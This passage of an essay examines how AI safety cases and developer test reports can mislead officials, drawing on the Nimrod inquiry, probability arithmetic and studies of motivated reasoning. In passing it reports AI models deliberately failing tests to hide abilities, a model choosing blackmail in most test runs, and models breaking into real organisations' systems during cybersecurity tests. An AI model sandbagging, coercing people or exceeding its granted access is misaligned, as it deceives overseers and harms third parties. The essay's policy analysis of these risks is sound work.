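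None of these experiments asked readers to decide whether an argument was sound. The students had to find risks in a document, and could get full marks without asking whether the document was right. An official can find "none of 50" in M's table immediately and still not realise how little it proves. A tidy layout might encourage *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for support for a conclusion rather than flaws in it. Holloway thought that anyone comparing notations should decide whether it is worse for an argument to leave people unconvinced of a true claim or to convince them of a false one. For a regulator, the second is usually worse because it could lead to the approval of a dangerous model. A useful experiment would therefore include some bad safety cases and count how often readers accept them.

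Participants in the table-and-diagram studies could consult the document while they answered, but a minister may read a briefing in the morning and have to answer questions that afternoon without it. Labunets and colleagues propose an experiment in which people study a table or diagram for a limited time and then answer from memory.

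## What a well-structured argument can hide

A reader can follow every step of a safety case and still accept a false conclusion. A clear structure shows which claims depend on which, but not how strong the evidence for them is. The best-documented failure of this kind comes from military aviation.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. *The Nimrod Review*, the report of the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, covers design faults going back decades and the aircraft's safety case, whose writers had declared the Nimrod safe about 18 months before the fire.

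According to the review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the work and a Ministry of Defence team carried out the third. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that nobody at the Nimrod's home base had helped write the safety case and very few people there knew it existed. He said its recipients had "signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

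BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The hazard that destroyed the aircraft was among those nobody had properly dealt with. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the review as blaming a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The review concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss.

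An official who knew nothing about fuel pipes could have found out that the work was unfinished by asking how many hazards were still open. Reviewers often fail to ask such questions. Haddon-Cave pointed out that an earlier inquiry, into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, had heard complaints that auditors followed the paper trail and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

One disaster cannot show how often safety cases fail, because nobody holds an inquiry into an accident that a safety case prevented. Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable" when used properly. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases" so that writers would manage risk instead of assuming safety. He also recommended giving the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major part in writing them. No frontier model has a 30-year record, but a company that has released several models without a catastrophe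 could easily assume that the next one is safe anyway.

### How weak support goes unnoticed

Selected evidence is hard to spot because every reported result can be true. Suppose the imaginary Model M solves 2% of hacking problems on average, and the developer tests it on five separate sets of 50 problems. M has about a 36% chance of solving none of the problems in any given set (0.98^50 ≈ 0.364), and about a 90% chance of solving none in at least one of the five sets (1 − 0.636^5 ≈ 0.90). A developer that publishes only a set with no successes can truthfully write that M solved none of 50 problems. The reader therefore needs a list of all the tests the developer ran, including any it abandoned.

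A well-structured argument can also hide unstated assumptions. The volunteers who tried to attack the simulated hospital network with M's help may have worked alone for an afternoon, while real criminals could work together for weeks. A reader who sees only "no volunteer got that far" has no reason to think about time or teamwork. Readers can look for such assumptions by asking what else would have to be true for the evidence to support the claim.

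A single word can narrow a claim. Haddon-Cave cites the safety engineer Tim Kelly's warning about diagrams that contain the claim "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and refer the reader to a separate list that shows a less simple position. The word "identified" also excludes every hazard that nobody looked for. Zvi Mowshowitz proposed a "Risks Not Considered" section in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his commentary on the company's 104-page first risk report. The section would cover at least the risks that other major laboratories list and give a reason for each omission, which in some cases could be a sentence or two.

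Tests can also understate what a model can do, because an attacker may put in more effort than the testers did. A model may recognise a test and behave differently than it would with a real user. It could fail on purpose at a dangerous task, or refuse a harmful request that it would otherwise accept. In the results, such a model looks just like one that is incapable or well behaved.

Ryan Greenblatt notes in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, a post published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that outsiders cannot rule out deliberate underperformance with much confidence because they know too little about how companies train their models.

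### Arguing for a conclusion chosen in advance

Confirmation bias affects the writers of a safety case as well as its readers. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) warns that teams who treat the safety case as paperwork are likely to write it after the fact and look for support for what they have already built.

*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. Hobbs ran an experiment to test whether the notation writers use influences the structure of their argument. A paper by the software company BlackBerry QNX refers to "some evidence" that Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) leads to confirmation bias, because the analyst sets out to find an argument that the system is safe. This is a reason for caution about GSN, but it is weak evidence of what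 officials will believe, because an effect on how engineers build an argument may not carry over to how readers judge it. Writers of a prose safety case can also start from the conclusion that the system is safe.

Greenblatt thinks the task is more of a problem than the notation. He expects that asking researchers to argue that a model is safe will damage their judgement, especially since the company would very likely carry on even if they could not make a good case. They would then be under pressure to make the company look as good as possible. He would rather have companies publish a risk report with the strongest evidence for and against danger, including incidents, staff interviews and places where the evidence is too thin to rule out a risk. Outside experts would comment on the report, which would not have to state how large the risk is.

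Greenblatt also sets out the main reply from supporters of safety cases, which concerns the burden of proof. Evidence about AI risk will probably be sparse, and companies can avoid looking for more. A risk report might then conclude that "there's no compelling evidence for risks", which sounds like permission to go ahead. If the company had to write a safety case instead, the same lack of evidence would prevent it from showing that its model is safe, which sounds like a reason to stop.

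Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but he predicts that an emphasis on safety cases will mostly produce bad ones, and that pointing out their faults will not be enough to make anyone act. This is persuasive where publication is voluntary and nobody outside the company can reject the document, but less so where a regulator can refuse permission, because a bad safety case would then have consequences for the developer. Greenblatt is also open to a compromise in which the developer writes a safety case and the risk report includes it along with criticism.

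Other defenders argue that writing a safety case helps the people who write it. Buhl and colleagues argue that writers have to make hidden reasoning explicit, which can expose gaps and disagreements, though they acknowledge the criticism that safety cases create false assurance. In a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic said his team had spent more than two years on the subject, including writing detailed safety cases for hypothetical future models. Working on a real one, with the security and evidence the company actually had, changed the team's focus "quite dramatically". This is one team's view of its own work, and writers can learn a great deal from producing a document that still misleads an official.

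### What safety engineers dislike about AI safety cases

Specialists in older industries also object that AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to aviation and nuclear power, but leave out much of what engineers in those industries do (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and testing is only one step. AI safety cases mostly rest on the developer testing a finished model and finding nothing seriously wrong. Feakins and colleagues want the argument to start before training, for example with what the developer did about dangerous material in the training data.

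They also found a fault in a published template for a cyber inability argument. Its claim that the system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. A reader who sees a claim with test results beneath it could easily miss this.

In their alternative, the developer lists the hazards, removes those it can, reduces the others and records the risk that remains. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it. British regulation uses the standard "as low as reasonably practicable", under which the owner may stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. A legislator could call the named owner to give evidence.

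Feakins and colleagues see Greenblatt's complaint as support for their own. In their view, a proper safety case already requires engineers to collect evidence of risk throughout development, so his criticism applies to how AI researchers use the method. This is a fair description of the ideal, but the Nimrod safety case fell far short of it, even though it came from an established industry. Feakins and colleagues also report that the Ministry of Defence considered Haddon-Cave's idea of risk cases and rejected it.

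Evidence that the traditional methods work is thin as well. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Alexander, Hawkins and Habli, a co-author of the 2026 criticism, warned that researchers had hardly studied whether safety cases improve safety. The main review of their effectiveness relied on existing literature and interviews with practitioners, and accounts of successful projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes". All three work on safety cases, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

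Habli and colleagues add that the poor evidence on whether safety cases work does not show that they fail. Few safety cases are public, companies rarely share data, and no manager would pay to assure the same system twice just to compare the results. They think researchers should ask whether a safety case does more good than the same effort put into something else, such as meeting detailed technical standards. That alternative is weak for frontier AI at present because the field has few settled standards. Governments may therefore have good reason to ask for safety cases, but they should not treat the method's long history as proof that it works.

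### How confidence shrinks

A safety case can also look stronger than it is because small doubts about each part combine. The argument for Model M has four sub-claims and depends on the assumption that M performed as well as it could in the tests, which makes five conditions. If the top claim needs all five, and each is independently 95% likely to be true, the chance that they all hold is 0.95^5, or about 77%. A reader who sees "95%" five times may expect the conclusion to be about 95% likely.

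Without independence, the chance that all five conditions hold is still at least 75%. Each has a 5% chance of failing, and the chance that at least one fails cannot exceed the sum of those chances, which is 25%. The chance that all five hold is highest, at 95%, if they either all hold or all fail. The table assumes that the sub-claims are together enough to establish the top claim, and a missing sub-claim would lower every figure.

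| Necessary sub-claims, each 95% likely | Chance that all hold, if independent | Lowest possible chance | Needed for each to reach 95% overall, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 75% | 99.0% |
| 7 | 70% | 65% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 60% | 50% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 36% | 0% | 99.7% |

*Assurance 2.0*, a method for building and assessing safety cases, includes this kind of calculation. The assessor first checks whether the sub-claims, if true, would establish the top claim, then judges how likely each of the lowest-level claims is, given its evidence. The assessor then combines the results by multiplying the probabilities or adding up the doubts, as in the table's second and third columns. Throughout, the team records reasons for doubt and tries to resolve them.

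Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), who set out the method, attach probabilities to an argument only after it has passed the check on logic. They see the numbers as mainly useful for judging leftover doubts and for less critical systems, where a company can accept less confidence in return for less effort. The numbers therefore supplement the argument and do not replace it, especially when the danger is a catastrophe.

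Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried the method on a small part of a cyber inability argument. Each of its seven components needed a confidence of 99.3% for the whole part to reach 95%. They thought such figures would be very hard to justify, particularly for judgements about the future, and a full safety case has far more than seven components. They add that a developer might do better by supporting one claim with several different arguments. If M's inability rested on two independent arguments, each 80% likely to be sound, the chance that at least one was sound would be 96%. But both would fail if M had hidden its abilities in all the tests.

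Outsiders may be unable to reproduce these figures because the probabilities at the bottom of the argument are personal judgements. One team might put each of seven components at 99% and get about 93% overall, while another, with the same evidence, might put each at 90% and get about 48%. Unless the developer explains its judgements, a regulator cannot tell which team is being reasonable. *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, by Viger, Joyce and colleagues, describes a review of 12 techniques for assessing confidence in safety cases in other fields, which found examples of untrustworthy results from three.

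Barrett and colleagues suggest automating the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts makes and refines estimates, by replacing the experts with language models. An outsider could then rerun the same procedure, which would make the estimates easier to reproduce, though the models could make the same mistake every time.

Officials also need to distinguish confidence in an argument from the risk stated in its conclusion. Suppose a developer argues that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is one in ten million, and a reviewer is 95% confident in the argument. She thinks the chance could be one in a thousand if the argument is wrong. Her overall estimate is then about one in 20,000 (0.95 × 0.0000001 + 0.05 × 0.001), or 500 times the developer's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so lowering the developer's figure further would barely change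 her estimate.

### Putting doubts on the page

Writers can reduce the pull towards a fixed conclusion by recording defeaters, the specific reasons to doubt their argument. *Eliminative argumentation* builds this into the diagram. It extends GSN with boxes for doubts, each of which the writer must answer with evidence or leave visible as a remaining risk. For Model M, with invented answers, a list might look like this:

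| Defeater | What it challenges | Developer's answer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers could buy malicious software and need M only for instructions. | Sub-claim 1, that there are only two routes | None | Open |
| M recognised the tests and failed on purpose. | The evidence for sub-claims 2 and 3 | M also failed when testers offered it rewards for success. | Partly answered |
| Hospital software has easier flaws than the 50 test problems. | The step from the test to sub-claim 2 | Two hospital engineers judged the problems similar. | Answered |

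A non-specialist can see at once that the first doubt has no answer, and can ask whether two engineers are enough to settle the third.

Viger and colleagues tested eliminative argumentation at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, by writing a safety case for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, which can do serious damage if they stray. One claim was that a signal to remove the beam would arrive within 100 microseconds. A defeater was that damage to the signal line could block the signal. They answered that a damaged line goes silent, and the system treats silence as an order to remove the beam.

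Four engineers, working from public documents, produced a diagram with 506 boxes, 105 of which were defeaters. The whole project, including internal review, took 91.9 working days. Three senior CERN experts then checked the results. Ten of the defeaters they confirmed as relevant were not detailed in the public documents. By the end, the two groups had identified 108 relevant defeaters between them. The engineers had correctly marked 102 of these (94%), and the experts rejected none that the engineers had marked as relevant.

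These results are encouraging, but they don't show that CERN had overlooked ten dangers, since its staff may have known of problems that the public documents left out. The 94% probably also overestimates the share of doubts the method catches, because the CERN experts reviewed an argument that the engineers had already written, and nobody could count the doubts that both groups missed. Three of the four engineers worked for a company that specialises in safety cases, and the study did not compare the method with any other. Viger and colleagues expect lower scores on less mature systems, which would include any new AI model.

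The defeaters also helped the engineers find connections between parts of the system. Each engineer had worked on one part, and when one could not answer a doubt, the answer was often in another's work. An AI developer could benefit in the same way if, for example, the team that builds a request filter relies on another team to notice when users get around it.

A developer still chooses which defeaters to write down, and could list mostly doubts that it can easily answer. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend including challengers from outside the company whose explicit goal is to find flaws.

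### Disclosing choices about testing

Some of the most important doubts concern decisions that look purely technical. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from the system card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI counted the model's refusals in capability tests as successes, assuming it could have done the tasks. This makes Astra look more capable, and so more dangerous, than counting them as failures would. Martino Lena finds the choice defensible, but points out that it reflects a view about whether overestimating or underestimating the model's abilities is worse, and that nothing in the system card shows this was a judgment rather than a technical necessity.

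The decision about when to stop testing can also affect how much danger a team reports. A team that stops as soon as its model has failed 50 problems will report less danger than one that goes on to try better tools and more computing time. Even if both teams describe their methods accurately, a reader who doesn't know why each one stopped may attribute the difference to the models.

Martino Lena wants the European Union's AI Office to publish a list of the points in a model's development at which such judgements arise. Companies would have to state what they decided at each point and why, but the Office would not tell them what to decide. It could then compare companies and question those whose choices stood out. The Office has been able to demand documents and run its own evaluations since August 2026, so it has some power to follow up.

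The proposal is untested, and a long list could add to the bulk that Haddon-Cave criticised in military safety cases. For a single test, though, the disclosure can be short. The developer of Model M might write: "We chose 50 problems in advance and ran no others. We stopped after one attempt at each because of cost. M refused four problems, and we counted these as failures." An official who reads the last sentence learns that M may have been able to solve up to four of the 50 problems, and that "solved none" depended on how the developer counted refusals.

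## How officials' prior beliefs affect their reading

An official who knows how a developer counted a model's refusals may still misread the score because of *motivated reasoning*, the tendency to judge evidence by whether it supports what one already believes or wants. Researchers have looked for it in serving politicians and civil servants, using evidence about schools, wages and foreign aid rather than AI.

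### The same numbers under different labels

Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, surveyed 954 Danish city councillors, 39% of those in office. Some saw the table below, without its last column, and had to choose the school that performed better.

| | Satisfied parents | Dissatisfied parents | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| School A | 107 | 32 | 77% |
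| School B | 47 | 9 | 84% |

School B is the right answer, but anyone who compares only the first column will choose School A, because it has more than twice as many satisfied parents.

Other councillors saw the same numbers with "public school" and "private school" in place of A and B. The researchers swapped the rows for some of them, so the public school did better in one version and the private school in the other. Earlier in the survey, the researchers had asked councillors whether they preferred public or private provision of services. A separate group did the same task with figures on road maintenance.

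With neutral labels, 73% to 77% of councillors chose correctly, and their views on privatisation made no significant difference. With political labels, an estimated 84% to 98% chose correctly among councillors whose views the figures most strongly supported, compared with 38% to 61% among those whose views the figures most strongly contradicted. The labels significantly changed the effect of councillors' views in three of the four comparisons.

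The neutral groups make this a strong design, because if one political side were worse at arithmetic, the difference would have appeared with schools A and B too. A plausible explanation is that councillors checked the sums only when the first column gave an answer they didn't like.

A matching sample of 1,006 Danish citizens was about as biased as the councillors on schools but showed no clear bias on roads. The councillors were biased on roads too, at least when the private supplier did better. Politicians' views can therefore affect how they read figures even on topics that aren't major political battles.

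Prior beliefs can affect how civil servants read data, despite their professional duty to be impartial. In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) gave a puzzle to staff of the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development, 2,878 of whom took part in the wider survey. One version compared patients who did and did not use a skin cream. The other compared places that did and did not raise the minimum wage, and showed whether their poorest residents' incomes rose or fell. The numbers were identical in both versions, but 65% answered correctly about the cream and 45% about wages, which is worse than guessing.

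Ideology may not explain that whole gap, because the two descriptions also differed in method. The skin-cream study was an experiment on patients, while the minimum-wage study compared places that had chosen their own policies. Comparing staff by their opinions on inequality gives better evidence of ideology's effect. When the data contradicted their views, staff at either extreme were 6 to 7 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than those in the middle. Opinions on inequality had no such effect on answers about skin cream. The effect is much smaller than the one in Denmark. Staff with economics degrees were more accurate overall, but the gap between the two subjects was not significantly smaller for them.

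### Whether more evidence helps

Baekgaard and colleagues expected that enough evidence would overcome councillors' preferences. They gave councillors figures comparing a public and a private provider of rehabilitation for injured patients. Some saw one line of results, others three or five, and every line favoured the same provider.

When the private provider did better, the gap in accuracy between the two ends of the political scale grew from 28 percentage points with one line to 50 with five. This was mostly because accuracy rose from 77% to 92% among councillors who liked the result. It changed little among those who disliked it. The gap also grew when the public provider did better, but that increase could have been due to chance.

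The paper on this experiment shows that extra evidence failed to help the councillors who disliked the answer, and that it may have helped those who liked it. The researchers gave a stronger account in Good Authority's *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*. Its full headline adds that politicians "double down" when they get more evidence, which the paper does not establish.

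In *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, Christensen and Moynihan found that politicians resisted attempts to reduce motivated reasoning more than the public did. But Hjort and colleagues found that Brazilian mayors wanted the results of programme evaluations, and that seeing them could affect which policies the mayors adopted. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, call these effects arguably modest.

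### How far a new result moves a reader

Reading a result correctly is only the first step, since an official must also decide how much it should change her mind. *Bayes' rule* gives a standard for this. In a simple case, the new estimate is the old one plus k × (result − old estimate), where k is the weight on the new result. The weight should be large when the reader was unsure beforehand and the result is precise:

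k = (variance of old belief) / (variance of old belief + variance of result)

Suppose an official believes that Model M's filter blocks 80% of harmful requests, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and a new test gives 90%. If the test is equally precise, the weight she should give its result, k, is 0.5, and she should move to 85%. If the test's standard deviation is 15 points, k is only 0.1 and she should move to 81%.

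*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) tested whether readers follow this rule. The 400 participants were government officials, aid organisation staff and researchers, and about a fifth were officials. They estimated how much a cash-transfer or school-meals programme would raise school enrolment, assigning probabilities to a range of answers to show how sure they were. They then saw two invented study results and estimated again. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied whether the results were mostly better or worse than the participant expected, and whether the confidence intervals were narrow, wide or missing.

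Participants updated more on good news than on bad news. They also responded too little to the width of the confidence intervals, although the evidence for this was weaker. Vivalt and Coville calculate that after six studies, a typical participant would expect a programme to raise enrolment by 4.5 percentage points, whereas Bayes' rule gives 4.1. Her range of plausible effects would also be about a third too narrow. These figures are rough, since only 55% of the answers implied a weight between 0 and 1, as Bayes' rule requires.

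Officials expected larger effects than researchers did and were more certain of them, despite knowing less about the programmes. But the groups did not differ significantly in how they responded to new results. Their disagreements may therefore come more from what they had read before than from how they reasoned.

The preference for good news does not appear in every study. *Belief updating*, a laboratory experiment on financial decisions, found no sign of it. According to The Living Library's *How people update beliefs about climate change*, people who strongly believed in man-made climate change revised their beliefs more when forecasts were worse than expected. Neither study was about officials, but the findings suggest that some readers of a safety report may not lean towards reassurance.

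### Aids that worked, and one that mostly did not

Toma and Bell tested two ways of helping officials notice the size of an effect. They recruited 191 US federal employees, mostly senior, from 22 agencies. Each employee read descriptions of six imaginary programmes and gave the highest cost at which each programme would be worth funding. The descriptions included how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it changed the outcome that mattered or only a step towards it. The best version of a programme had up to 1,000 times as much impact as the worst.

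The officials' valuations had an *elasticity* of 0.33 with respect to impact. In practice, they thought a programme with ten times the impact was worth only about twice as much (10^0.33 ≈ 2.1). Two aids made them more responsive:

| Display | Elasticity | Rise in value for ten times the impact |
|---|---|---|
| One programme at a time | 0.33 | 2.1 times |
| With a calculator showing yearly cost per person helped | 0.53 | 3.4 times |
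| Two versions of a programme side by side | 0.59 | 3.9 times |

Officials may have good reasons not to value programmes strictly in proportion to their impact, such as a programme's political appeal. But fixed preferences don't seem to fully explain their answers, because the calculator changed those answers using only facts that were already on the page. Both aids worked mainly by lowering the value officials gave to weak programmes. The benefit did not carry over to later decisions made without an aid, so a developer would need to include one in every report.

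Safety reports could use the same methods, though none of these studies tested them on AI. The rewritten risk estimate for Model M already shows the chances with and without safeguards side by side. Without that comparison, an official might treat a tenfold reduction in risk as a modest improvement.

In a further experiment by Vivalt and Coville, people took better account of precision when they saw the sample size instead of the equivalent confidence interval. For the refusal test in Clark's testimony, "13 of 24 questions" may therefore convey the uncertainty better than "between 35% and 72%", though a report can include both.

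Discussion had mixed results. Banuri and colleagues gave their puzzle to 81 economists at a staff retreat, first alone and later in pairs. Accuracy rose by 12%, but that could be because the economists were seeing the puzzle for the second time.

Talking in pairs did not help with another problem, the effect of wording on people's choices. In the main survey, staff chose between a certain outcome and a gamble for treating a disease expected to infect 12,000 people. When the options described how many people would be saved, 22% chose the gamble, compared with 65% when the options described how many would die. A developer can similarly report that a model refused 91.5% of harmful requests or that it failed to refuse 8.5%. Reporting both figures would at least stop the developer from choosing the more flattering one.

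### When different readings are both reasonable

Two officials can disagree about a safety report without either being biased. Baekgaard and colleagues acknowledge that a councillor might sensibly combine one table with what she already knows about public and private schools. They think motivated reasoning is more likely, because they asked councillors to judge only from the table and because prior knowledge cannot explain why extra evidence widened the gap. The first reason is convincing, but the second is weaker because the widening was statistically clear only when the private provider did better.

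Outside an experiment, officials should use what they already know. Suppose one official thinks there is a 10% chance that Model M can give attackers serious help, and another thinks the chance is 60%. Both read that M failed every test problem. They agree that a harmless model would produce this result 95% of the time, and that a dangerous one would do so 30% of the time, either because the tests were weak or because it failed deliberately. By Bayes' rule, the first official should now think the chance is about 3%, and the second about 32%. They still disagree widely, although both read the result correctly and lowered their estimates.

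Officials can also agree on the risk but disagree about what to do. If delaying M would do harm C and a serious attack would do harm H, delay is worthwhile when the chance that it would prevent such an attack is greater than C/H. An official who thinks an attack would be 20 times as harmful as a delay should delay M if that chance exceeds 5%. For an official who thinks it would be 100 times as harmful, the threshold is 1%. If both put the chance at 2%, the second should delay M and the first should not.

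A better sign of motivated reasoning is a wrong answer to a factual question, such as which model refused more often. Another is when an official rejects a test they would have accepted if it had shown the opposite result.

### A test report on a model that divides its readers

None of these experiments measured how officials' views on AI regulation affect their reading of test results, so applying their findings to safety reports is an inference. An official who opposes new rules might accept that M solved none of 50 problems without asking how many attempts it had. The same official might read that Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 84% of runs and immediately ask about the prompt. A supporter of regulation might question the first result and accept the second. Both questions are reasonable, but asking them only about unwelcome results is biased.

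The Danish results also suggest that a longer system card may not bring these two readers closer to agreement. The effect of prior beliefs could be weaker for AI, because many legislators may not yet have firm views on it. It could also be stronger, because safety reports are far harder to understand than a table with four numbers, and they give a reader more places to stop when she finds an answer she likes.

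Schiff and Schiff ran a field experiment on AI policy with US state legislators. They sent some legislators messages built around a story and others messages built around expert information. The two kinds drew about the same engagement, measured by actions such as opening a message or following a link. These actions aren't proof that a legislator understood the message or even saw it, since an aide could have opened it and never passed it on.

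Researchers could test for motivated reasoning about AI by relabelling the Danish table. The rows might become "companies with outside testers" and "companies that test their own models", and the columns "no serious incident" and "serious incident". Legislators would state their views on regulation before seeing the table, and some would see the rows labelled only "group A" and "group B".

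## How trust in a developer's report is formed

Officials can rarely repeat a developer's tests, so how far they believe a safety report depends partly on whether they think the company is competent enough to find its model's dangerous abilities and honest enough to publish what it finds. A company can have either quality without the other, and one with both can still issue a weak report, for example by basing a large conclusion on a small survey of its own staff.

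*Warranted trust* rises and falls with the actual reliability of the document or its author. An official who believes a weak report may expose the public to a danger the developer missed. One who dismisses a sound report may delay a useful model or, if the report was a warning, ignore a real danger.

An official who becomes more suspicious of all reports will believe fewer weak ones but dismiss more sound ones. Suppose that 70 of 100 reports are sound and 30 are weak. An official who believes them all makes 30 mistakes, and one who dismisses them all makes 70. An official with a check that catches 80% of the weak reports and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones makes 13 mistakes, believing 6 weak reports and dismissing 7 sound ones.

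### Who paid for the research

Drug companies, like AI developers, pay for much of the research on their own products, and several experiments have tested how doctors react to such funding. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) gave 269 American internists summaries of trials of three invented drugs. They randomly varied the rigour of each trial and whether the summary named a drug company, the US government's National Institutes of Health (NIH), or nobody as the funder.

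The doctors recognised good methods and were more willing to prescribe drugs tested in rigorous trials. But between two equally rigorous trials, they rated the industry-funded one as less rigorous, had less confidence in its results and were less willing to prescribe the drug. They trusted NIH-funded trials most. Kesselheim said in Medical Xpress' *Can disclosure hurt the translation of research?* (2012) that doctors marked down high-quality and low-quality industry studies by similar amounts.

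The experiment has two weaknesses. According to NEJM Clinician, the industry-funded summaries also listed a financial tie between the lead author and the company, so the effect of the funding alone is unclear. According to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), the doctors knew that the researchers were studying funding disclosures, which may have encouraged them to look sceptical.

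Two other teams hid the purpose of their experiments from participants and found no clear effect of disclosing industry funding. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014), French doctors read summaries of 75 real industry-funded trials. Their confidence was 0.4 points lower on a scale of 0 to 10 when the summaries named the funder and the authors' financial ties. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 1.3 points to a rise of 0.4, so a moderate effect is still possible. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019), Dutch psychiatrists rated the credibility of an invented trial at an average of 4.6 out of 10 with a funding disclosure and 4.8 without one.

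| | Kesselheim and colleagues | Buffel du Vaure and colleagues | Tijdink and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 269 US internists | 354 French general practitioners | 395 Dutch psychiatrists |
| Summaries each person read | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Did readers know the purpose? | Yes | No | No |
| Effect of disclosing industry funding | Less trust | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The Dutch psychiatrists agreed, with an average score of 8 out of 10, that a company can influence a study's results when the researchers asked them afterwards, but they had not applied that belief to the summary they were given.

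The number of summaries may help explain the difference. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* explains that each American doctor saw the full range of funders, which made the contrast obvious. Officials may similarly forget who wrote a system card when they read it alone but discount it heavily when they read it alongside a government assessment, though nobody has tested this.

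Some discount is reasonable because a reader of a trial summary cannot see whether the company left another trial unpublished, changed the outcome it was measuring or compared its drug with a weak alternative. If companies do these things more often than other researchers, their studies deserve less confidence, though The Incidental Economist points out that nobody knows how much less. An official reading a system card likewise cannot see tests that the developer ran and left out. Even with their discount, the American doctors preferred rigorous industry trials to poor ones. Discounting becomes a mistake when it leads doctors to reject well-supported treatments or officials to reject well-supported reports.

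The experiment closest to an official's situation involved government policy analysts in British Columbia. UBC Okanagan's *Do think tanks matter?* (2016) describes how Doberstein, a professor at the university, changed only the named source of a policy report. The analysts found the report more credible when it appeared to come from academics than from a think tank or a research-based advocacy group. Doberstein thought that many were taking shortcuts and giving academics "a free pass". He repeated and extended the experiment in *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (2017), with similar results. None of this research concerned AI, and think tanks, unlike AI developers, do not have a model to sell.

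Readers can allow for an author's interests only if they know about them. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that five of the 17 people who wrote an article urging a high standard of evidence for strong AI rules had not disclosed their industry positions. One was Meta's vice president of AI research. A later note on the article disclosed that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but not which ones. By contrast, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues disclose in their Carnegie study of California's law that one co-author has since joined Anthropic and that an adviser, Dean Ball, has joined OpenAI.

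### The warning about Claude Mythos Preview

Companies sometimes publish bad news about their own products. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. Anthropic claimed that the model could disable software used by power plants, banks and armed forces. Ball reports in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jay Powell, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called an urgent meeting of bank leaders. Others doubted that the model was as dangerous as Anthropic claimed.

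There were good reasons to take the warning seriously. Anthropic was giving up sales by holding the model back. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to repair the flaws Mythos had found in important software. These companies employ people who can tell whether a reported flaw is real. Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, added that the model's abilities were roughly what close observers expected from its size and computing power.

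The sceptics also had reasons for their view. Most outsiders could not test a model that Anthropic had not released. Calling a model too dangerous to sell also advertises its power to customers and investors. The companies in Glasswing had reason to take part even if Anthropic had exaggerated, because they gained early help with their own security. And the meeting of bankers shows only that Powell and Bessent thought the danger was possible.

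People may be inclined to believe a company that reports bad news. The Dutch psychiatrists rated the invented trial's credibility at 5.1 out of 10 when the new drug did no better than an existing one, and 4.3 when it did better. This gap was about the same with and without a funding disclosure, so reporting against its own interest gave a drug company no added credibility. The comparison with Mythos is imperfect, because a failed trial makes a drug harder to sell, while a reputation for hacking can make a model more attractive.

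How much the warning should raise an official's estimate of the danger depends on how likely Anthropic was to issue it if the danger were not real. Suppose she began with a 20% chance that a new model could do what Anthropic described, and she is 90% sure that the company would issue a warning if the model could. If she thinks there was a 30% chance of the same warning without the danger, Bayes' rule raises her estimate to 43%. If she thinks that chance was 60%, her estimate rises only to 27%. Either figure could justify a meeting with the banks, since a meeting takes little effort and a successful attack on them could do great harm, but a ban on the model would need stronger evidence.

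### Congress and the July disclosures

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, beginning in April. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. An outside evaluator, Irregular, ran the tests, and a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told they had no internet access.

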